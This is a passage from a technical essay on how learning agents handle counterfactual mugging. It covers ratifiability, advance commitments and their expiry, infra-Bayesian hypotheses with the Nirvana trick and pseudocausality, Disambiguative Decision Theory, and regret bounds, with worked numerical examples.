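The theorem restricts which policies a learner can settle on, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which some learners almost surely never do. A learner that treats each round separately (γ = 0) will settle in the fresh-coin game, because on tails paying always yields −$100 and refusing always yields $0. With a larger γ, the learner's estimates for paying and refusing also include the value of later rounds. That value changes as the learner's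 own behaviour changes, so the learner may switch back and forth for a long time.

A second theorem covers learners that stop exploring. If such a learner settles on a policy, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is *weakly* ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it takes in a given state are equally good. The theorem does not rule out always paying, which meets this condition because it takes only one act on tails. A learner that begins with a very low estimate of the value of refusing, and never tries it, can go on paying Omega forever. But it would pay the idle and contrary Omegas just as reliably, so its success is luck and it has learned nothing about which Omega it faces.

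Bell and colleagues also prove results about how often a learner takes each act in the long run, even if its policy never settles. These results cover only problems with a single state, which excludes the two-state game. They do apply if the agent draws its policy before the toss and Omega sees only the probability p, because every round then starts from the same state. One result is that if two acts each keep a positive share of the rounds, always taking one must be worth as much as always taking the other. Always paying is worth $4,950 a round and always refusing is worth nothing, so the shares can't settle at a mixture of the two.

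Scoring whole policies avoids the problem, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that do this usually end up with the best of the policies they consider. But there can be too many policies to compare. An agent facing ten situations with two acts in each has 20 act values to learn, but 1,024 deterministic policies to compare. One possible remedy is to learn a function that predicts a policy's value from its description, although Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical this would be.

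In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) take the ratifiability theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. They built a small agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, and it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent handles only problems without states, and they did not test it on counterfactual mugging.

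### One coin for every week

Demski's weekly game in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* keeps the repetition but reuses a single coin toss, so if the coin lands tails, the agent never sees heads. Omega tells the agent only in the second week that it is reusing the first week's toss, and only in the third, when the agent asks, that it will always do so.

Demski assumes that the agent can afford $100 a week, values every dollar equally, and discounts later weeks so that the totals stay finite. An updateless agent then has the same reason to pay every week. Choosing between always paying and always refusing has the same structure as choosing once, and policies that pay only in some weeks fall between the two. But Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth.

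Policy-level learning does not help here. The agent can pick "payer" or "refuser" at random each week and score the week as a whole, but on tails the week contains only Omega's request and the agent's answer. Weeks as a payer therefore average −$100 and weeks as a refuser average $0, the same averages an act-level learner would get.

With a fresh coin each week, the standard error of a payer's mean payoff shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, but when every week's result depends on the same toss, it stays at $5,050 however long the game lasts. If Omega came every week but tossed a new coin only once a year, the agent would learn about as much in ten years as in ten rounds of the fresh-coin game. And if Omega tossed only N coins and then reused the last result forever, the agent would have a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of never seeing heads, no matter how many rounds it played.

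In a footnote, Demski asks for a guarantee that an agent facing repeated muggings with independent coins eventually learns to pay. No such guarantee is available for the single-coin game, and an agent that eventually updates on every old fact will at some point stop paying.

### Committing before the toss

In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy proposed another change, which is to let the agent commit in advance. Kosoy wrote that the assumption about Omega then becomes "empirically verifiable", and that a reinforcement learner with incomplete hypotheses can therefore solve the problem after all.

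Advance commitment adds a step to each round of the fresh-coin game. Before the toss, the agent binds itself either to pay on tails or to refuse, and Omega can see which. Committing is an act, so it becomes part of the agent's history. When the coin lands heads, a payer and a refuser now have different histories, so a standard hypothesis can predict $10,000 for one and nothing for the other. The agent can test such a hypothesis in the ordinary way.

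Even an act-level learner can learn to pay in this version. In the situation "before the toss", committing to pay averages $4,950 and committing to refuse averages $0, and the learner keeps scores of this kind. The ratifiability theorem no longer rules this out, because Omega now responds to an act the agent has actually taken.

Commitment also removes the updateful agent's reason to refuse. When it commits before the toss, heads is still possible, so it counts the $10,000, and if the coin then lands tails, it no longer has a choice. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent able to commit in advance should do so, and they disagree only about what an agent that hasn't committed should do.

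None of this helps in the game with a single coin. The agent can commit only once, before the toss, when it has not yet seen Omega do anything. It will learn that committing to pay was a good idea only if the coin lands heads, and by then it has no further commitment to make.

Kosoy is not convinced that counterfactual mugging is a "fair" problem, meaning one that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve, and does not claim that every such agent needs to be able to commit. But Kosoy suggests that an agent might want to create a successor that can make commitments if it suspects that its world contains games like Omega's.

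### How long a commitment should last

Demski was not satisfied and asked, in the same thread under Finnveden's post, whether an agent that can bind itself would make stupid commitments before it has learned enough about the world, and suffer from them forever.

Suppose, for example, that the agent starts with a prior of 30% for the honest Omega, 30% for the idle one and 40% for the contrary one. Committing to pay is worth 0.3 × $4,950 − 0.7 × $50 = $1,450 a round, and committing to refuse is worth 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000, so the agent commits to refuse. If Omega is in fact honest, the agent receives nothing at the first heads, which rules out the contrary Omega and leaves the other two equally likely. Committing to pay would now be worth 0.5 × $4,950 − 0.5 × $50 = $2,450 a round, and refusing would be worth nothing.

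If the first commitment binds the agent for life, the agent makes this discovery too late to change course, so committing in ignorance is in effect a trap. Its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is $4.95 million. If the commitment lasts for one round, the agent can change course after the first heads, which takes two rounds on average, and its expected regret is $9,900.

Kosoy replied that commitments have to expire after some finite time. The agent could still ruin itself if the environment contained traps of its own, but Kosoy regards that as a separate problem. Expiry is a complete answer for the fresh-coin game, because a commitment there has to last only from the toss until Omega's request in the same round. The agent loses nothing by letting it lapse and making a new one.

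Other games need longer commitments. If Omega tosses the coin today and asks for the money in ten years, a five-year commitment doesn't help, because Omega can foresee that the agent will refuse once the commitment has expired. In Demski's game with a single coin, no finite commitment is long enough. An updateful agent that commits for N weeks pays for N weeks on tails and then stops, so on heads it collects $10,000 a week for N weeks and then nothing. Its regret over T weeks is $4,950 × (T − N). An agent that already knew Omega to be honest would want to commit for life, but an agent that is still learning shouldn't commit to anything for that long.

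Demski agreed that expiry generally gives the right result, except in games where each agent can gain by committing first. Agents in such games may race to commit before they have thought properly. Demski still hoped for a scheme without these races and without an arbitrary cutoff. Kosoy doubted that the cutoff had to be arbitrary and thought the agent might be able to choose any finite cutoff as it went along.

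Demski then listed some ways of doing that. The agent could name a time limit when it commits, or a date by which it will name the limit. A more general scheme uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The agent names an ordinal when it commits and must name a smaller one at each later step. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the commitment will eventually end, though nobody need know at the start how long it will last.

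These schemes keep the commitment finite, but they don't determine how long it should be. Demski compares this choice to one in work on agents that reason about logic, where the designer decides how long an agent thinks before it fixes its policy for day n. An agent that thinks less is closer to being updateless but takes longer to perform well, and too little thinking leaves it worse off. Demski would prefer to judge a commitment scheme by whether it helps the agent achieve a good bound on regret. Neither Demski nor Kosoy proposed such a bound in the thread, and they left open when a commitment should end.

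### The last encounter

An agent that has learned to pay over many rounds might still have no reason to pay in the last one. Kosoy and Demski approached this problem through discounting in the thread under Finnveden's post, using the example of a repeated Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices.

Demski imagined that the meetings are so far apart, and the agent discounts the future so steeply, that the extra money from taking both boxes today outweighs everything it could gain from a better reputation. So the agent prefers to take both boxes at each meeting. But it would also prefer to have been the sort of agent that predictably takes one, and it would commit to taking one box at the next meeting if it could.

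Kosoy answered that the agent should take both boxes, because it cares much more about the present than the future. If it could make a commitment that the predictor would see, it would take both boxes today and promise to take one next time.

To Demski, this looked like the inconsistency that hyperbolic discounting produces, where someone plans to be patient next year but is impatient when next year comes. Demski found it plausible that the discounting was at fault but suspected another problem too. An agent that takes both boxes can imagine the strategy of taking one and regret not following it, and with the right definition of that regret, a learner might come to take one box. Kosoy was not persuaded, because the agent gives the first round the most weight and would end up with less if it took one box in any round.

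Demski conceded the point for a predictor whose first guess is fixed, but not for one that can get the first round right by reasoning about the agent. Kosoy asked how the agent would know it had met such a predictor. It might know from having met many of them, one after another, but then it would already have learned that taking one box gets the money.

Kosoy seems right about the agent with steep discounting. The record-keeping Omega is a close parallel, since an agent with γ below 0.02 that refuses to pay is not mistaken about its own interests. Kosoy adds that steep discounting is a poor setting for studying learning anyway, because an agent that starts in ignorance needs time to learn and has to care about what happens afterward.

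Demski's next case is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on steep discounting. The agent may be facing the last problem of this kind that it can expect to meet. However patient it is, it can't gain in a later round by taking one box now, so it takes both. The predictor can predict this, so the agent gets less than one that would predictably have taken one box. Demski adds that the loss tends to spread backwards. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes in the last round whatever it did before, taking one box in the second-last round gains the agent nothing later either, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before that.

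How many payments are lost in Omega's game depends on how Omega predicts. If Omega mechanically checks the agent's last answer, the agent has no reason to pay in the final round. Paying in the round before still gives it an even chance of $10,000, so only the final payment is lost. If Omega also knows when the game will end and what the agent will do then, the unravelling that Demski describes can begin.

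The usual test for learning can't determine whether the agent should pay in the final round, because an agent can pass the test either way. Refusing once adds at most $4,950 to expected regret. Averaged over T rounds, that is at most $4,950/T per round, which goes to zero as T grows.

Demski also suggested that an agent could practise for a problem it has never met by spending part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly chosen problems. Treating each one as a separate episode, it might discover that it does better when it decides early enough for a predictor to see. Kosoy thought this sounded "sort of reasonable" and outlined how a learning agent might do it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would gain from the practice within each episode. In Omega's game, it would learn to pay if episodes start before the coin toss, but to refuse if they start after the coin lands tails.

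The same division appears at the end of a long fresh-coin game. Suppose the agent has played 1,000 rounds, is certain that Omega is honest, and knows that this round is the last. The coin has just landed tails. An agent that had been paying to protect its reputation now refuses, while an agent that committed itself before the toss has to pay. A policy-level learner pays if it sticks to the policy it chose before the toss, but it can't learn from experience whether to do so. Its records show that payers average $4,950 a round, but also that it got nothing back in any round where it paid on tails.

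## Hypotheses in which the world responds to the whole policy

The policy-level learner does well in the fresh-coin game by comparing rounds in which its policy is to pay with rounds in which its policy is to refuse, without any model of how Omega works. A more ambitious remedy is to give the agent hypotheses that can express Omega's rule, so that it can use the rule in planning. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, provides such hypotheses. According to AXRP, it is meant to solve two problems: the true world may lie outside everything the agent can consider, and the world may be able to simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it would do. Counterfactual mugging is an example of the second problem.

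### A prediction inside the world

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is an incomplete hypothesis of the kind Kosoy used for XOR blackmail, written as a set of possible worlds. The agent judges each policy by how it does in the worst of them. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that the left lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and that the right lever pays out with probability 0.4. The agent values the left lever at 0.3, so it pulls the right one. It doesn't average over the range, because the hypothesis assigns no probabilities within it. Uncertainty without probabilities is usually called Knightian uncertainty.

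Writers on the theory imagine an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the world in the set that is worst for the agent. Murphy is only a device for working out a guarantee. If the true world is in the set, the agent does at least as well on average as it would against Murphy. Kosoy justifies using the worst case by this guarantee, since an agent that reasoned from the best case would have no comparable one.

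The hypothesis for the honest Omega has a hidden state, which holds the policy Omega has predicted for this round and what the agent has observed in the round so far. A round goes like this:

1. The prediction is either "payer" or "refuser". The hypothesis gives no probability for either, so Murphy chooses.
2. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, a predicted payer receives $10,000 and a predicted refuser receives nothing.
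3. On tails, Omega asks for $100. If the agent does what the prediction says, the round ends with the usual payoff.
4. If the agent does anything else, that world stops there. A perfect predictor could not have made this prediction, so the course of events contradicts itself, and its probability drops out of the calculation.
5. When a round ends, the prediction for the next one is open again.

Each step depends only on the current state and the agent's act, as in an ordinary model with hidden states, and not on what the agent would do in some other branch. The dependence on the whole policy comes from leaving the prediction open and then deleting the cases where it turns out wrong.

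Because of the deletions, the probabilities in such a world may add up to less than 1. In the theory, sets with missing probability are *fuzzy*, and sets of ordinary probability distributions are *crisp*.

### The loss from paying and from refusing

The theory usually works with losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For Omega's game, a convenient scale is

loss = 1 − (dollars received + 100)/10,100.

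Receiving $10,000 then has a loss of 0, and paying $100 has a loss of 1. Receiving nothing has a loss of a = 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990. Deleted probability contributes no loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome.

Two policies and two predictions give four cases. Each cell below lists the tails branch first and the heads branch second.

| | Omega predicts "payer" | Omega predicts "refuser" | Worst case |
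|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

When Omega predicts correctly, the figures are those of Nesov's game on a new scale. A payer loses $100 on tails and wins $10,000 on heads, which averages 0.5 on the new scale, and a refuser gets nothing either way, which is 0.990. When Omega wrongly predicts that a payer will refuse, the payer gets nothing on heads, but on tails its payment contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability disappears. When Omega wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, the refuser gets $10,000 on heads and again contradicts the prediction on tails.

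For each policy, Murphy does best by predicting correctly. Paying therefore has a worst-case loss of max(0.5, 0.5a) = 0.5 and refusing has one of max(0, a) = a, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks for c and offers R, the worst-case loss is still 0.5 for paying and is R/(R + c) for refusing. Paying then has the lower worst-case loss exactly when R is more than c, which is also when an agent planning before the toss would choose to pay.

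This result depends on deleting contradictions. If an agent could pay after Omega had predicted a refusal, and lose its $100, Murphy would always predict "refuser". Paying would then have a loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.995, against 0.990 for refusing, so the agent would refuse. The result also depends on counting a contradiction as the best possible outcome. If it counted as receiving $0, both policies would have a worst-case loss of 0.990 and the agent would be indifferent.

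The *Nirvana trick* is an earlier form of the same idea. In the 2020 version of the theory, an agent that contradicts a prediction goes to Nirvana, a special observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so it never makes a prediction that the agent has any chance of contradicting. A milder version gives the agent the maximum ordinary reward in every later round instead. Deleting the probability is equivalent to this milder version, because zero loss forever is the same as maximum reward forever.

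The two versions can give different results when a contradiction is unlikely or far in the future. Infinite reward still deters Murphy in those cases, but the maximum ordinary reward may not. The 2020 write-up used infinite reward because it covers more problems and matches UDT more fully, but described the finite-reward version as mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory.

### After the coin has landed tails

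So far the agent has chosen its policy before the toss, when even an updateful agent would prefer a policy of paying. The theory also has an update rule, and an agent that follows it still pays after seeing tails.

Aryal and colleagues describe the rule for a simple finite setting. For each world in the set, the agent keeps a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and an offset b. It values a reward function f at

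λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out some branches, the agent removes them from μ, as a Bayesian would. But it also calculates the reward those branches would have contributed and adds it to b.

Aryal and colleagues did not apply the rule to Omega's game, but the calculation is short. Let reward be 1 minus loss, so winning $10,000 is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0.0099, and losing $100 is worth 0. Contradicting a prediction is also worth 1. After tails, each possible prediction keeps a weight of 0.5, and its offset is the reward it would have produced on heads.

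| Prediction | Offset from heads | Value if the agent pays | Value if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Refuser | 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.005 = 0.0099 |
| Worst case | | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

Each act's worst-case value is 1 minus its loss calculated before the toss, so the ranking is the same. The full rule also rescales the values afterwards, but this doesn't change which act ranks higher. Without the offsets, paying would have a worst-case value of 0 and refusing 0.005, so the agent would refuse.

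In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, such an offset would make no difference, because there would be only one world to evaluate and its offset would be the same for every act. Here the offsets differ between the two predictions, so they affect which prediction is worst for a given act. Aryal and colleagues confirm that the rule reduces to Bayes' rule when all of the agent's uncertainty is of the ordinary kind.

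This removes two of the obstacles that keep a learning agent from paying. The agent's hypotheses can now express Omega's rule, and its update no longer discards the heads branch. But this offers no new argument to someone who thinks the heads branch should stop mattering after tails. The update rule includes the offset to make later choices agree with the plan made before the toss, and the two sides dispute whether later choices should agree with that plan.

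### Pseudocausality

A model that evaluates the agent by its worst case might lead the agent to choose badly in a problem where Omega really does predict correctly. This doesn't happen in the long run if the problem satisfies a condition called *pseudocausality*.

Let ν be a decision problem that specifies, for every policy π, how likely each outcome of an episode is when Omega predicts π correctly. An episode is one complete run of the problem, and an outcome is the full sequence of acts and observations in it. Write supp ν(π) for the outcomes that have a positive probability under π. Write C(π) for the outcomes in which every act is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations are. Then ν satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

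if supp ν(π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

If the left-hand side holds, an agent following π never does anything that π* would not have done, so the two policies can differ only in situations that never arise under π. The condition requires any such π to do as well as the best policy, π*.

Counterfactual mugging passes this test because the best policy is to pay, and a refuser's behavior visibly differs from a payer's whenever the coin lands tails, which happens half the time.

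The main theorem concerns repeated episodes with a discount factor γ close to 1. If ν satisfies pseudocausality, the lowest loss achievable in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest loss achievable in ν as γ approaches 1. In that case, any family of policies, one for each γ, that approaches the lowest loss in the model also approaches the lowest loss in ν, so an agent that learns to do well against Murphy also learns to do well against the real Omega.

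A policy's loss in the model is never less than its real loss, because Murphy can always choose the correct prediction. For the other direction of the proof, suppose the agent plays π* in every episode. Murphy may be able to push its loss above the optimum with a wrong prediction, but pseudocausality ensures that the agent will contradict any such prediction with some positive probability. Each harmful misprediction therefore multiplies the remaining probability by at most some α < 1, so after m of them at most αᵐ remains. If m is large, that is too little probability to contribute much to the loss, and if m is small, the affected episodes hardly matter to a patient agent.

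#### A problem that fails the condition

The standard example of failure is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. The agent's loss is 0 if it receives $1 million, 0.999 if it receives $1,000 and 1 if it receives nothing.

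Two agents that would each take both boxes if the large one were empty can differ in what they would do if it were full.

| | Omega predicts "takes one when full" | Omega predicts "takes both when full" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one when full | Box full, gets $1 million: 0 | Box empty, gets $1,000: 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Takes both when full | Box full, contradiction: 0 | Box empty, gets $1,000: 0.999 | 0.999 |

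Against the real Omega, the agent in the top row gets $1 million and the greedy agent gets $1,000, but they have equal value in the model. Murphy can predict that the better agent is greedy and leave the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. More episodes don't help, because Murphy can repeat this every time. The definition classifies this case correctly, because the greedy agent always finds the large box empty and takes both boxes, as the better agent would if it found the large box empty.

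Adding a little noise fixes the problem. Suppose Omega fills the large box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. An agent can now collect up to $1,001,000, so after rescaling, receiving $1 million is a loss of about 0.001 and receiving $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. If Murphy predicts in every episode that the agent would take both boxes, the better agent finds the large box full with probability ε each time. When it does, it takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction. After n episodes, only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability remains, and the average loss from these mispredictions is about 0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

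With ε at 1%, that is 0.989 after one episode, 0.366 after 100 and less than 0.001 after 700. The greedy agent stays at 0.989. Murphy can do a little better by mispredicting for a while and then stopping, but those episodes shrink as a share of the total. In the long run the better agent's loss approaches 0.001, its true value.

#### A coin that never lands tails

The same failure appears in Omega's own game if the coin always lands heads and Omega still gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid on tails. This example is not from the literature. Being a payer costs nothing and earns $10,000 a round. But a refuser never faces tails, so it never does anything a payer would not do, and pseudocausality fails. In the model, Murphy can predict "refuser" for every agent, and no agent's actions will contradict the prediction. Both policies have a worst case of 0.990, so the agent has no reason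 to be a payer.

The condition also holds if the coin lands tails one time in ten. A payer's true loss is then 0.1. A false prediction of "refuser" gives it a loss of 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891 in a single round, but the average falls to 0.345 after ten such predictions in a row and keeps falling. With a fair coin, the model assigns the payer its true loss from the first round, though only narrowly, since the false prediction yields 0.495 and the true one yields 0.5.

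Kosoy considers pseudocausality a very natural condition because a real agent is never absolutely certain which problem it faces. If it met a situation to which its hypothesis gave zero probability, it should conclude that the hypothesis was wrong. This seems a good reason not to worry about coins that never land tails, but it is less reassuring when the coin lands tails once in a million tosses. The theorem applies in that case, but the misleading prediction takes about a million rounds to lose even two thirds of its force.

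### Disambiguative Decision Theory

In 2025, at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Kosoy presented a shorter statement of the same approach, later named *Disambiguative Decision Theory*. It needs no hidden states. The agent has a belief B, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, possibly with some probability missing. To evaluate a policy π, it keeps only the outcomes in C(π) and takes the worst case. It chooses the π that minimises

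the maximum, over θ in B, of the sum of θ(h) × loss(h) for all outcomes h in C(π).

The belief itself is ambiguous about what the agent will do, and crossing out the inconsistent outcomes removes the ambiguity, hence the name.

For Omega's game, B is built from two distributions, one for what happens to a payer and one for what happens to a refuser. To evaluate paying, the agent keeps the payer's whole distribution, which has a loss of 0.5, and the heads half of the refuser's, which has a loss of 0.495. It drops the tails half of the refuser's distribution because the agent refuses to pay in that half. Both losses are from the earlier table.

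Kosoy measures the theory against functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, which picks the policy that would have the best results if it were the agent's policy. That theory needs a meaning for "if this were the agent's policy" even when the agent's program rules it out, and Kosoy thinks it unclear how to supply one. Disambiguative Decision Theory asks only for a belief, which a learning agent could acquire. The two theories agree on any problem that satisfies pseudocausality as defined above, once the problem repeats enough times. (Kosoy's 2025 terminology calls this condition *stability* and uses "pseudocausality" for a stricter one that doesn't mention losses.)

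Another of Kosoy's examples shows why the repetition matters. Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. As in counterfactual mugging, the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other. The best policy is to press the same button, A or B, whichever way the coin lands.

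The numbers below are worked out for this illustration. Let $4 be a loss of 0, $3 a loss of 0.25 and nothing a loss of 1. An agent that always presses C has a loss of 0.25. If an agent always presses A, Murphy can predict A on heads and B on tails. The agent then gets nothing on heads and contradicts the prediction on tails, which deletes that half of the probability, so its loss is 0.5. C is therefore the better choice under the theory in a single round. Over n rounds, Murphy can inflict an average loss of at most 0.5/n on the agent that always presses A, because every misprediction deletes half the remaining probability. This equals the loss from C at two rounds and is lower from three rounds on.

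In the same example, adding 1 to every loss makes the theory recommend A in a single round. This is awkward because the addition makes every outcome worse by the same amount, so it ought not to change the recommendation. The change occurs because deleted probability doesn't receive the extra 1, which leaves pressing A with a worst case of 1 and pressing C with a worst case of 1.25. Kosoy acknowledges the oddity and suspects that learning may make it unavoidable.

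Letting the added constant grow without bound leads to what Kosoy calls Idealized Disambiguative Decision Theory. In the limit, Murphy can use only predictions that the agent has no chance of contradicting, as with infinite reward in Nirvana. This version gives an optimal policy for every problem that satisfies the condition, without any repetition. In games that allow advance commitments and satisfy a suitable version of pseudocausality, some policy that makes no commitment is always optimal.

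Kosoy nevertheless thinks the idealised theory is incompatible with learning, because its verdicts jump when a probability reaches zero. With Omega's unusual coin, for example, the payer's loss equals the probability of tails if that probability is positive, but is 0.990 if it is exactly zero. An agent that has seen a thousand heads in a row can't tell these cases apart, and no amount of further evidence would let it.

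### Learning which Omega is real

The pseudocausality theorem specifies what an agent should do if it has the right hypothesis. An agent that starts in ignorance would have hypotheses for the honest, idle and contrary Omegas, and perhaps many other things, and would have to learn which to rely on.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines a policy's regret under a hypothesis as its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under that hypothesis. Learnability is defined as before, with this regret in place of the ordinary one. Traps are still a problem, because an ordinary world is a set with one member, so the two worlds with buttons leading to Heaven and Hell remain an unlearnable class.

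More can be learned when there are no traps. Any class of *infra-bandits* is learnable. These are levers whose results in each round may follow any distribution from a fixed set. The strategy that works for ordinary levers with random rewards works here too. Murphy may mislead the agent by making a bad lever look good for a while, but the lever gives high rewards during that time, and the agent switches once its average reward drops below what another lever guarantees. The same page reports a more general result by Kosoy for crisp hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

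For games like Omega's, the most useful condition is that time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. Kosoy points out that a finite class of such hypotheses is learnable by Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among levers whose payoffs an adversary controls. The agent treats each hypothesis as a lever, and pulling it means following the policy that is best under that hypothesis for one episode. In the long run, Exp3 does nearly as well as always pulling the best single lever. If one of the hypotheses is true, its lever earns at least what the hypothesis guarantees, so the agent earns at least nearly that much in the long run.

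With the three Omegas, the lever for the honest one is to pay, and the lever for each of the other two is to refuse. So the algorithm compares rounds under a policy of paying with rounds under a policy of refusing, as the policy-level learner does, and Omega must again be able to see which policy the agent has drawn. For this small class, infra-Bayesianism finds no better policy than direct comparison would, but it adds a description of Omega that can be included among hypotheses about the rest of the world, and a proof that an agent can learn the whole collection.

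Recent work bounds how fast such learning can go. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved upper bounds on regret for certain classes of levers with sets of possible distributions, and lower bounds in some special cases. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover a much wider range of problems. In their framework, the agent makes a decision in each of T rounds, and a hypothesis assigns each decision a set of distributions over the agent's observations. Regret is T times the best reward per round that the agent could guarantee under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst world that fits that hypothesis.

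A decision in this framework can be a whole policy for an episode, so the honest Omega can be modeled without deleting any probability. Under this hypothesis, choosing to be a payer gives an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, and choosing to be a refuser gives $0 for certain. Appel and Kosoy don't work through this case, but the fresh-coin game fits their definitions.

Appel and Kosoy count a class as learnable if regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1, which is a little stricter than requiring average regret to approach zero. Learnability depends on how much an agent can be forced to lose while its decisions fail to reveal which hypothesis is true. They measure this with a quantity that depends on ε, roughly the distance within which the agent can't tell hypotheses apart. If this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate the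 hypotheses well enough from its observations, the class is learnable. If the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm learns the class.

Their best-known type of example is an episodic problem with S states, A acts and H steps per episode, where Murphy has some freedom over each transition. Over T episodes, they prove a regret bound of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of ten, and the old one by a factor of less than five. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T.

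Neither this bound nor the general theory covers all of the earlier argument. In the episodic example, the transitions depend on states and acts, so there is no predictor. The general theory allows only crisp sets. It therefore applies to Omega when the agent chooses whole policies, but not to the fuzzy construction in which wrong predictions disappear. For that construction, the theorem on pseudocausality gives a limit but no rate.

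*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also questions how much the guarantees help in a complicated world. Its example is an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns and assumes the worst about everything else. If the agent then has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain, the guarantees no longer give it a reason to avoid the stove. Similarly, an agent benefits from the honest-Omega hypothesis only if its class includes that hypothesis, or one close enough to it, from the start.

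### A coin fixed for life

All these results rely on many episodes, each with a fresh coin toss. In Demski's weekly game, Omega reuses a single toss forever. The agent can describe its situation in two ways, and it can't learn to pay under either.

The hypothesis can treat each week as an episode. Since a reused coin may land tails every time, the hypothesis must then let Murphy choose the coin's result as well. Murphy chooses tails, which gives paying a loss of 1 and refusing a loss of 0.990, so the agent refuses. The hypothesis no longer includes the fair chance of heads that made paying worthwhile.

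The agent can also treat its whole life as one episode that begins before the toss. The hypothesis then keeps its fair coin, pseudocausality holds, and the earlier calculation applies with a lifetime of payments in place of one. An agent that had only the honest-Omega hypothesis would pay every week, even after a hundred weeks of tails, because it would still count the offset from the heads branch. But it would have no second episode in which to correct a mistake. If the class also contains the contrary Omega, the agent risks the same weekly regret as before, whether it always pays or always refuses.

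Making the agent more patient doesn't help, since the episode lengthens along with the agent's life. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* rules out a similar case by requiring that hypotheses not mention the agent's horizon. Its example is a stove that burns anyone who touches it during the first half of the agent's life and afterwards turns things to gold. An agent could test this only by spending half its life being burned, and a longer life would make the test longer. The agent in Demski's game is worse off, because after tails it could not learn whether Omega was honest even by paying all its life.

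## Priors that permit or prevent learning to pay

Infra-Bayesianism replaces part of the prior with worst-case reasoning. An ordinary updateless agent has only its prior, so it will pay Omega only if that prior already favours paying when Omega asks.

### How much weight the honest Omega needs

Suppose the prior gives weight w₁ to the honest Omega, w₂ to the idle one and w₃ to the contrary one. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying gains $4,950 if Omega is honest, loses $50 if Omega is idle and loses $5,050 if Omega is contrary. The agent therefore pays when

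4,950w₁ − 50w₂ − 5,050w₃ > 0.

The idle Omega has little effect on the result. An agent that gives the honest Omega 6%, the idle one 90% and the contrary one 4% still pays, because its expected gain from paying is $297 − $45 − $202 = $50. If the contrary Omega has no weight, the honest one needs just over 1% for the agent to pay. But when the honest and contrary Omegas have equal weight, the expected gain is negative whatever weight the idle one has, so the agent refuses. With only those two in the prior, the honest Omega has to be about 1.02 times as likely as the contrary one for the agent to pay.

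A prior that slightly favours the honest Omega is therefore enough for the agent to pay, but a prior broad enough for learning may not favour it. The usual example of such a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and roughly halves the weight for each extra bit of program. If the contrary Omega takes one more bit to describe than the honest one, the agent pays, unless the idle Omega is more than 48 times likelier than the honest one. If the honest Omega takes the extra bit, the agent refuses. The two rules differ by little more than a "not", and it is far from obvious which is shorter in a given programming language.

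### Acting as if it had learned

These weights needn't decide the matter, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. The 90% accurate report from the earlier calculation is an example. Suppose it takes the form of testimony that Omega is honest, which appears before the toss with probability 0.9 if Omega is honest and 0.1 if Omega is contrary, and the agent gives each Omega a weight of 0.5. The policy "pay after such testimony, otherwise refuse" differs from always refusing only when the testimony appears, so it gains

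0.5 × 0.9 × $4,950 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $5,050 = $2,227.50 − $252.50 = $1,975.

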